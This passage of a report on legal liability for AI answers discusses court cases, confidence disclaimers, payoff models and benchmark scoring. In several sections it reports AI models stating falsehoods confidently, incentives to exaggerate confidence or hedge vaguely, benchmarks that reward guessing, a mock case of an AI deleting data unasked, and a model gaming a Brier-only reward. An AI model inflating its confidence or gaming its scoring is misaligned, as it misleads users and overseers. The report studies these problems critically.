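To win in court, the firm that lost its customer would have to prove more than a wrong forecast. The defendant would have to be a company, because an AI system isn't a legal person. The usual legal claims have no separate test for stated confidence, but confidence matters as evidence of what an answer meant, whether a reasonable person would have relied on it, and whether the company took enough care. Courts have ruled on few false AI answers so far, and the main cases concern existing facts, not forecasts.

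### When it is reasonable to rely on an AI's answer

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that correctly ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

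In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The last column below is this report's analysis of where stated confidence could matter, not part of the ruling.

| Element | The tribunal's finding | How stated confidence could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Air Canada owed its customer one | Very little, since the duty comes from the relationship |
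| Untrue or misleading statement | The chatbot's answer was misleading | "90%" isn't untrue just because the event fails to happen |
| Negligence | The airline took too little care over the chatbot's accuracy | A badly inflated figure may show that nobody checked it |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to distrust the chatbot | An unqualified answer gives people less reason to check |
| Resulting loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the full fare | A confident answer is more likely to have changed the decision |

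Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It also rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't discuss how sure the chatbot sounded, but nothing in the chatbot's answer gave Moffatt a reason to doubt it. Relying on the answer would have been harder to defend if it had begun with a warning that the refund rules might have changed. The case also doesn't show whether a disclaimer in the small print would have protected Air Canada, because the airline pointed to its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.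 Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described the ruling to fellow legal scholars as a low-level decision with only superficial analysis.

A statement about a refund rule describes an existing fact, while a statement that parts will arrive on Friday is a prediction. Courts can still hold a forecaster liable for a careless prediction. In *Esso Petroleum v Mardon* (1976), the oil company had estimated that a new filling station would sell 200,000 gallons a year by its third year. The station sold 78,000 gallons in its first fifteen months. England's Court of Appeal held that Esso had promised that it had prepared the estimate with reasonable care, though it hadn't guaranteed the figure. Esso broke that promise because its staff didn't revise the estimate after local planners made the company put the pumps at the back of the site, away from the main road.

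Under that approach, if a 90% forecast failed, the firm's case would depend on whether the 90% figure had a sound basis. A log of earlier forecasts could help show whether it did. If the answer had been "probably", the court would have to decide what chance the word conveyed. The firm would find it harder to defend relying on an answer of "60%".

### General disclaimers and specific warnings

Developers often warn users that their chatbots make mistakes. The best-known ruling on whether these warnings protect developers from liability is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for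 defamation.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026) gives three independent reasons in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, since knowing that a system can make mistakes isn't negligence in itself, as the ABA Journal reports. Third, he couldn't recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

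OpenAI repeatedly warned users, including Riehl, that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed. Anyone who read those warnings had good reason to suspect that the summary couldn't have come from the document.

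Riehl also knew about the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that he established within an hour and a half that the summary was false. Because these facts supported the same conclusion as the disclaimer, we can't tell from the ruling whether a general disclaimer would have been enough by itself. Walters had argued that it shouldn't be. In a brief quoted by Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits not knowing whether a story is true but tells it anyway.

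Specific warnings have a good claim to more weight because they help people decide which answers to check, while a general disclaimer only gives them a reason to check. Suppose 20% of an assistant's answers are wrong. If every answer carries the same disclaimer, a reader should still put the chance of an error at 20%. Now suppose the assistant attaches a specific warning to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. An answer with the warning has a 60% chance of being wrong, and an answer without it has a 10% chance.

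### Courts that have given disclaimers less weight

In May 2026, a regional court in Munich took a much stricter view of a confident AI answer. Google suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a publisher's name. People who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results. It opened with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to other companies that a law firm had warned about, though none of the cited pages made that connection.

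LG München I (2026) held that the summary was Google's own statement, not a display of other people's content. The court based this partly on the confident "Yes", which it saw as going beyond a presentation of links. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Search engines in Germany had normally been liable only after someone told them about an obvious violation.

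Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is usually liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The summary made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to treat every summary as untrustworthy and read all the links.

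This doesn't directly contradict *Walters*, because the Munich case concerned what ordinary searchers would understand, whereas the Georgia court considered one well-informed journalist who had received explicit warnings. The publisher also wanted an order to stop Google repeating the claims, and German law doesn't require proof of fault for such an order. A prominent warning that the summary had combined sources about different companies might have helped Google, but the court didn't have to consider one.

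The order is an interim injunction. Google has announced an appeal, according to Security Management, and says the decision isn't final. In its public response, reported in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeats the argument that people can verify what they read.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court also declined, for now, to let Google rely on its disclaimers. The activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, many accusing him of crimes. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its warnings meant no reasonable person would have relied on the answers.

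On 24 July 2026 the judge refused, because she had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. In *Walters*, by contrast, the court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require anyone to have believed a defamatory statement, whereas Riehl's disbelief had counted against Walters.

The judge hasn't found Google liable. At this stage she had to accept any allegation that was possible, however unlikely. Starbuck alleged that the AI had told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe this answer while calling the AI a habitual source of falsehoods. The judge replied that the figure might be true and that the parties could test it later.

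As a public figure, Starbuck will have to prove "actual malice", meaning that those responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says he sent Google's lawyers two written notices before the first of the 22 statements. In *Walters*, by contrast, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect that particular error. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads that ruling as implying that a developer can't have acted with actual malice if it takes steps to reduce such errors. A general disclaimer may be a weaker defence if the system keeps repeating a specific falsehood after the developer has been told about it.

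That could also matter in a suit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. Google told the press that it had acted quickly to fix a false AI Overview about the company. But PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that a search in November 2025 still produced the claim that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River.

### Whether a hedge turns a fact into an opinion

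Defamation law treats facts and opinions differently, so a hedge could in principle decide a case. The Munich court defined a factual claim as one that evidence can prove true or false. An opinion reflects the speaker's own attitude and can't be true or false, so the law protects it more strongly. Under a 2025 decision of Germany's Constitutional Court, a conclusion normally counts as an opinion if the average reader can see it is conjecture. "The company may be connected to a known fraudster" could therefore get more protection than "the company is connected to a known fraudster".

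The court ruled against Google even though both versions of the summary contained hedges. One mentioned only "indications" of scams, and a heading in the other referred to the "alleged" scam. The court treated the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, but banned it because it rested on a false factual claim, the supposed link to the other companies. The injunction covers even the claim that there are indications of scams.

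The court also gave less weight to an AI's opinion than to a person's. It reasoned that the opinion was the output of an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction, and that Google offered it mainly to further its business. The court accepted that Google can invoke freedom of opinion but found that the publisher's interests outweighed it in this case. Security Management overstates the ruling by reporting it as a finding that AI statements have no free speech protection.

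American defamation law draws a similar line. In a dispute that didn't involve AI, a Texas judge ruled that AT&T hadn't defamed another telecoms company because its statements were "not objectively verifiable", according to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Defeats Texas Defamation Claims in Email Integrity Attack* (2026). But adding "I think" to an accusation isn't enough to avoid liability. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court said that calling someone a liar "in my opinion" still implies that the speaker knows facts showing the person lied.

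Vague wording can therefore protect a speaker because it leaves nothing definite to disprove, which also makes vague forecasts hard to score. It protects much less when the sentence contains a checkable claim. For example, "There may be problems with this supplier" is hard to disprove, but a court can check "This supplier was probably convicted of fraud" by looking up whether there was a conviction.

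### What makes a warning meaningful

American securities law has the most developed rules on which warnings protect a forecaster. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win damages from a listed company over a failed forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements". The statements must name important factors that could make the actual result differ from the forecast, so a general reminder that the future is uncertain isn't enough.

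Courts have looked closely at whether companies' warnings still matched the facts. In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss a suit against Baxter, a medical products company that had listed several specific risks. The court reasoned that the list might have left out the risks Baxter considered most important, and that it hadn't changed when the company's circumstances did. In a 2015 case about the electronics company Harman, another appeals court held that a warning isn't meaningful if it describes a problem as a possibility when it has already occurred.

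This protection doesn't extend to a chatbot's answers about deliveries or diseases, but its test is easy to apply to them:

| Warning | Does it identify a reason the answer could be wrong? |
|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes." | No |
| "This answer may be out of date." | Only vaguely, unless it gives the date of the information |
| "I couldn't open the document you asked me to summarise." | Yes |
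| "My records for this carrier end in March, before its depot closed." | Yes |

The third warning resembles the one Riehl received. By this standard, OpenAI's case would have depended more on what ChatGPT told him about the missing document than on its standard notice.

A meaningful warning doesn't have to include a probability. A company can say that losing a major customer "could" reduce its revenue without estimating how likely that is. The law encourages forecasters to explain what might go wrong, but does little to make them state the odds. It also protects some overconfident forecasts that carry no warning. Investors must then prove that the company actually knew its forecast was false, so executives who sincerely believed an absurdly optimistic figure may escape liability.

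### Experts who reassured a town

Courts have sometimes judged experts who gave too little warning. In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. On 31 March, experts met there to assess the danger. The minutes record the view that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term, though nobody could rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, had already told a television interviewer there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. An earthquake on 6 April killed more than 300 people.

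Relatives testified that some victims usually went outside after a tremor but stayed indoors that night because the officials had reassured them. In 2012, a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six of the experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

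In the end, only De Bernardinis, who had given the public an unqualified reassurance, was convicted. For the others, the appeal court considered whether their scientific assessment was sound and who was responsible for the message to the public, so the outcome doesn't show that the word "unlikely" protected them. Like Esso's estimate, De Bernardinis's statement also lacked good grounds. It was wrong about the science, because a series of small tremors doesn't rule out a large earthquake.

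The case also shows why causation can be easier to prove after a confident statement. People who are told there is no danger have a clear reason to stay inside. If the official had repeated the experts' view that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, some families might still have stayed inside, but it would have been harder to prove that they did so because of what he said.

### When a wrong answer counts as a defective product

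Someone hurt by a wrong answer might also claim that the AI system was a defective product. American law recognises three kinds of defect: a fault in manufacture, an unsafe design and a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings. Overconfidence fits the third kind best. If a developer knew that medical forecasts its system made with 90% confidence came true only 60% of the time, and didn't tell users, it would have left out a warning that could have prevented harm.

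Confident promotion can also undo a company's warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the company had printed warnings that its antibiotic could cause a fatal blood disorder, but had promoted the drug so heavily that doctors prescribed it for minor illnesses. California's Supreme Court held that a jury could find that the promotion had cancelled out the warnings. A lawyer could make the same argument about a chatbot that answers in an expert's tone above small print warning that it can make mistakes.

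American courts have traditionally not treated information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the contents of a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. An AI system that reads scans or plans doses looks more like a chart, while a chatbot that answers questions about mushrooms could resemble either a book or a chart.

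The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

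Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account how the manufacturer presents the product, including its labels and instructions. A developer that advertises a system as a reliable source of medical advice therefore raises the standard the system has to meet. A general disclaimer does little to lower that standard because, according to the directive's introductory recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

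The directive wouldn't have helped Moffatt or the firm in the shipping example, because an overpriced ticket and a lost customer are purely financial losses. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. The recitals also exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A court may therefore have to decide whether a false medical answer is a defect in the software or just false information.

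### How mock jurors divide the fault

Jurors in American negligence cases often have to divide fault among several parties by percentage. They can't assign any to the AI, but Nguyen and colleagues found that many people would like to. In their experiment, published in November 2026, 199 American adults each judged two of four cases in which somebody had lost $100,000. They divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers to both cases passed an attention check, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once.

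Participants assigned fault to the AI much more often when its part in the harm was clear. They gave it some of the fault in 40% of the answers about a system that leaked an author's manuscript and 37% of those about one that deleted business data, compared with 16% for a fake kidnapping, in which a scammer may never have used the AI's recording, and under 10% for a weight-loss plan that wasn't itself harmful. One participant assigned the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data, and the company none, because the AI had deleted the files without asking anyone.

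The researchers then told participants that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. Three people who had started with the same percentages in the manuscript case went in different directions:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three people's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First person's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second person's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
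| Third person's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first person moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, just as an employer is held liable for an employee's mistake. The second kept the other parties' shares in roughly the same proportions. The third shifted fault to the victim and the user, and gave the deployer less than before. If the victim had lost $100,000 and each party paid only for its own share, the deployer would owe $55,000 under the first answer and $30,000 under the third. The victim would bear $10,000 of the loss under the first and $25,000 under the third.

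How common this shift is depends on how much of the AI's share of the blame the deployer should have absorbed. If the deployer should have absorbed all of it, some went elsewhere in 71 of 97 answers (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. If the AI's share should instead have been divided among the other parties in proportion to their own shares, the user or victim got more than that in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people actively move blame towards the user or victim, because the higher one includes people who only scaled up their earlier answers.

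Assigning fault to the user rather than the company can also leave the victim with less money, because users usually have less than companies and may be unable to pay their share. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that careless deployers and users of generative AI should each be liable for the victim's full compensation. This wouldn't help when the victim is assigned fault, because the victim's share of the fault reduces the compensation owed.

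Some states also deny all compensation once the victim's fault reaches a threshold, such as 50%. After learning about such a rule, few participants changed their answers enough to affect the result. Their answers crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 among people who hadn't learned about a threshold. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to allow compensation, but gave essentially the same explanation as before.

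The weight-loss case included the kind of specific warning that helped OpenAI in *Walters*. The AI's diet plan told anyone with a kidney condition to consult a doctor first. The victim had such a condition, ignored the warning and added a weekly fast that a friend had suggested. On average, participants gave the victim 64% of the fault once they could no longer blame the AI, and most gave the deployer none. Participants also read a doctor's testimony that the diet itself had been safe, so these results can't be attributed to the warning alone. Measuring the warning's effect would require a version of the case without it.

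The participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, judged the cases online and alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. The experiment didn't vary how confident the AI sounded in any of the four cases, so it can't show whether participants would have assigned the deployer more of the fault if the AI had answered without caveats.

### What jurors make of an error rate

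One experiment comes closer to testing how information about uncertainty affects legal fault. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), American adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient.

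Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when an AI had contradicted the radiologist's finding, but agreement from the AI gave little protection. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist hadn't used AI. This rose to about 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had still reported none. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the figure was about 50%, which wasn't reliably different from the figure without AI.

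Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient towards the radiologist, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. Some learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, which gave the radiologist a reason to overrule it. Others learned that only 1% of the scans the AI cleared contained an abnormality, so a bleed that the AI had also missed was presumably hard to see.

The first of these reactions is open to question. If half of an AI's alarms are false, the other half are real, so each alarm means a 50% chance of a brain bleed. That is a strong reason to look again, because a second look takes little effort compared with the harm of a missed bleed. Participants may have taken "wrong half the time" as a reason to ignore the AI, but a lawyer for the patient could present the same figure as a 50% chance of a life-threatening condition, which would draw attention to the bleed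 instead of the AI's mistakes.

The experiment measured only the doctor's fault, not that of the AI or its developer. The figures also described the system's overall record, not its confidence about this patient. Jurors would have more evidence if the hospital kept the AI's estimate for each scan. A radiologist would find it much harder to justify dismissing an alarm with an estimated 95% chance of a bleed than one with a 10% chance, even if both came from a system whose alarms were false half the time.

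## What developers gain or lose by reporting honest uncertainty

A hospital that records its AI's estimates can check how often the alarms it gives with 95% confidence are real. Most users have no such record, and few wrong answers reach a court. A developer deciding how confident its system should sound therefore has to weigh an occasional penalty for exaggerating against the users it could gain. A small payoff model with invented numbers illustrates how the balance shifts.

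### The best probability to report

Suppose an event has a true chance *p*, which the system knows, and the system reports a chance *q*. Confidence wins users at a rate *a*, so the developer gains *aq*. People check a share *r* of the outcomes, and each check costs the developer the Brier score, the squared gap between the report and the outcome. The developer's average payoff is

$$aq - r\left[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\right]$$

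As *q* rises, the developer gains users at the rate *a* and collects penalties at the rate 2*r*(*q* − *p*). The payoff is highest where the two rates are equal:

$$q = p + \frac{a}{2r}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the best report is 100%.

If confidence wins no users, the developer should report the true chance, even if people check only one outcome in a hundred. If confidence does win users, the developer should exaggerate, and by more when people check less. With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.1, the best reports are:

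| Share of outcomes checked | Best report when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|
| All | 75% |
| Half | 80% |
| A quarter | 90% |
| A sixth or less | 100% |

Some exaggeration benefits the developer even when people check everything, because the penalty is the square of the error and so is small for small errors. Claiming 75% instead of 70% gains the developer 0.005 in users and adds only 0.0025 in penalties. Going from 75% to 80% would gain another 0.005 but add 0.0075 in penalties.

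A heavier penalty can make up for rare checks. If people check a quarter of the outcomes but penalize the developer four times the Brier score for each one they check, the best report is 75% again.

### A penalty that favours exaggeration

The Brier score discourages exaggeration only because it squares the error. A penalty equal to the plain distance between report and outcome, |*o* − *q*|, might seem just as fair, but it has the opposite effect. The expected loss is

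$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

Suppose a developer's penalty is the gap between the probability its AI reports and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the true chance is 70%, reporting 70% brings an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% brings only 0.30. The higher report reduces the penalty by 0.3 in the 70% of cases where the event happens and increases it by 0.3 in the other 30%. The developer therefore minimizes its expected penalty by having the AI claim certainty about anything more likely than not, even if people check every outcome and confidence attracts no users.

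Statisticians call a penalty "proper" if the honest report has the lowest expected loss. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is proper, but the unsquared difference is not. Public anger wasn't designed to be proper, so developers could still have a reason to exaggerate their AI's confidence even if people punished every confident error they noticed.

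### Saying "probably" instead

The developer can also have the system say "probably" instead of giving a number. Suppose people then blame the developer only after a miss, with a penalty of *m*. Assume also that confidence attracts no users (*a* = 0) and that people check every outcome (*r* = 1). At a true chance of 70%, the developer loses an average of 0.30 × *m* with the vague answer and 0.21 with the honest number, so the vague answer is better if *m* is below 0.70. In general, the vague answer is better if *m* is below the true chance, *p*.

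A developer could do better with a vague "probably" than an honest 70% even if people punished a vague miss more than a numerical one. The Brier score penalizes the honest 70% by 0.49 when the event doesn't happen and by 0.09 when it does, because 70% fell short of certainty. If people penalized "probably" by 0.60 after a miss and not at all when the event happened, its average penalty would be 0.18, compared with 0.21 for the honest 70%.

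More checking can therefore lead developers to be vague instead of exaggerating. Suppose that confidence again wins users at a rate of 0.1, that "probably" wins none, and that a vague miss loses the developer 0.40 when someone checks it. If people check a quarter of the outcomes, the developer does best by claiming 90%, for a net gain of 0.03, compared with a net loss of 0.03 for "probably". If they check every outcome, "probably" is the best choice, with a net loss of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for the best number, 75%.

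An organisation can close this loophole by scoring any answer without a number as if it were 50%. A vague answer then gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. The average penalty for an honest number is never higher than that, and it is lower whenever the system has any useful information.

### How the model compares with the evidence

Nobody has measured how much the developer of a paid AI product gains or loses by reporting honest uncertainty, but research on users, organisations and courts gives some idea of the direction of these effects.

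| | Users | Organisations | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from confidence (*a*) | Positive in some experiments, near zero in others | Unmeasured, and possibly negative where analysts fear blame | No direct gain, and a confident answer makes a user's reliance easier to defend |
| Share checked (*r*) | Low when checking takes effort | High only where someone keeps a log | Very low, though a single claim can be expensive |
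| Cost of a vague miss (*m*) | Similar to a failed "70%" for human advisors | Unmeasured | Unmeasured, though vague wording can leave little to disprove |

The evidence that confidence attracts people comes mostly from human advisors. In Sah and colleagues' study, participants who got no feedback moved further towards the more confident advisors. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' study of AI, first-person hedges made participants less willing to use a search engine. But Gaertig and Simmons found that people followed statistical advice slightly more when it came with a confidence interval. Developers may therefore be able to give an informative range without losing users, even if sounding unsure would drive some away. These experiments measured influence or willingness to use a system, not whether people switch products because of a hedge.

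The payoff model treats the share of outcomes checked as fixed, but sounding surer both attracts people and makes them less likely to check, so the model probably understates the temptation to exaggerate. When Sah and colleagues' participants had to give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, they checked about 32% of the unconfident advisors' answers but only 13% of the confident ones'. With *a* at 0.1 and a true chance of 70%, the best report would be 86% if people checked 32% of outcomes and 100% if they checked 13%.

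When users see every outcome, the AI's errors can hurt the developer. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the more people trusted the AI, the more often they switched to its answer when they disagreed with it. The correlations were between 0.80 and 0.95, but the researchers calculated them across levels of trust, which hides much of the variation between individual decisions. Low trust was most common among people using a version of the AI that overstated its confidence. That version was also right less often, 64% of the time compared with 71%, so the overstated confidence may not have been what lowered trust.

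It is uncertain how the penalty users impose for overconfidence changes with the size of the exaggeration. Stanciu and Fiser's participants took an advisor's confidence at face value even when it was 15 points too high, while players in Dhuliawala and colleagues' game bet less for the rest of the session after five flagrant errors in a row. If people forgive small exaggerations completely, a developer can add several points to every estimate without being penalized.

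The nearest evidence on the penalty for a vague miss comes from Collins and Mandel's stock experiments, where human advisors lost about as much credibility for a failed "likely" as for a failed 70% or 75%. If a failed "probably" carries the same 0.49 penalty as a failed 70%, that is below the 0.70 threshold, so vagueness comes out ahead in the payoff model. But participants also judged the two formats about equally after a success. If they don't penalise the number an extra 0.09 for falling short of certainty, words and numbers tie. Vagueness has the clearest advantage when an organisation scores numerical forecasts but not verbal ones.

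Inside organisations, the gain from confidence, *a*, may even be negative. If analysts expect more trouble for being sure than for being cautious, and *a* is −0.1, they do best to report a 70% chance as 65%. That would fit the Canadian intelligence unit's underconfident forecasts.

Courts examine very few answers, and nobody has counted what share of harmful answers lead to a claim. But a court can ask whether a forecast had a sound basis, as the judges did with Esso's estimate. That comes close to penalising the gap between what the forecaster said and what they had reason to believe, which the Brier score can't do with a single outcome.

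### Tests that reward guessing

Developers face similar pressure before a system has any users. They choose between versions of a language model partly by comparing scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks encourage models to guess rather than admit uncertainty. On these benchmarks, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by giving it, so to maximize its score it should never decline to answer.

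Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also records models' stated confidence and publishes their calibration error, but this doesn't affect the headline score.

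*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that none of four common benchmarks rewards a model for declining to answer, and that the problem gets worse when developers use a benchmark for training as well as testing. Multiple-choice tests are the worst case, because random guessing scores 25% on average when questions have four options. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a wrong guess and an honest refusal both score zero.

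Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model with confidence *c* can then expect

$$c - 3(1-c) = 4c - 3$$

points from answering and none from declining. At 80% confidence it gains 0.2 points on average by answering, at 70% it loses 0.2, and at exactly 75% it breaks even. Under ordinary grading, it would gain 0.7 points by answering at 70%.

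Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how ordinary grading affects a developer that tries to reduce errors. The researchers added a simple safeguard to four models that were current in late 2025 and tested them on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

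| Model | Right answers, without and with the safeguard | Right minus wrong answers, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 |

With the safeguard, GPT-5's share of right answers fell by 7 percentage points and its share of wrong answers fell by about 30. Most users would welcome that trade, but a developer competing on accuracy would see only the drop in right answers.

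The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. The safeguard now improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. The improvement at zero penalty is less impressive because the procedure picked the better of the two answers instead of declining. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

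Better grading can reward models for saying "I don't know", but it can't remove all such errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations don't directly cause them. Models first learn to predict text, and many facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model with only this first training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

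### Raters who prefer certain-sounding answers

Developers also train chatbots on human judgments. Raters pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined sets of these comparisons and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this kind of training among the sources of overconfidence because it rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

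In the payoff model, raters are users with a high *a* and a low *r*. They see both answers before any outcome is known, and often lack the time or knowledge to check the facts. A rater may compare an honest "about 70%" with a flat statement that is wrong, and never find out that it is wrong. A developer could raise *r* by giving raters the right answer, or by asking them to rate forecasts only after the event.

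Raters may sometimes have good reasons to reject a hedge, such as when the answer is easy to look up or the hedge doesn't make clear what is doubtful. A fair test would compare two versions of the same answer, one with an accurate probability and one without, to see whether raters still prefer the version without it when they know how often the model is right.

### Training with the Brier score

Developers can instead build the Brier score into the training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q*, and rewarded it with

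$$o - (q - o)^2$$

where *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They prove that the model earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. If that chance is *p*, the average reward is *p*², so better answers still earn more.

The first term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. This seems to happen in practice. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model trained on the Brier score alone had an almost perfect Brier score of 0.003 but got no questions right, although it had been right 9% of the time before training.

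Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions about passages of text. For many questions, they removed some of the passages needed to answer. They compared their reward with the usual one, which counts only correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error on similar questions | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
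|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model learned to report honest confidence with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds of question, training with the usual reward worsened calibration, while training with the Brier reward greatly improved it. But the average error was still large, at 21 percentage points. A developer that trained a system on trivia and sold it for forecasting deliveries would need to recheck its calibration.

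This reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' thresholds. Suppose a tester picks *t* at random between 0 and 1, awards *t* points for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model answers whenever its confidence *q* is above *t*. Its average score over all possible thresholds is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[o - (q - o)^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is Damani and colleagues' reward. A test with many thresholds therefore gives a model the same incentive as asking for its confidence and scoring the number it reports.

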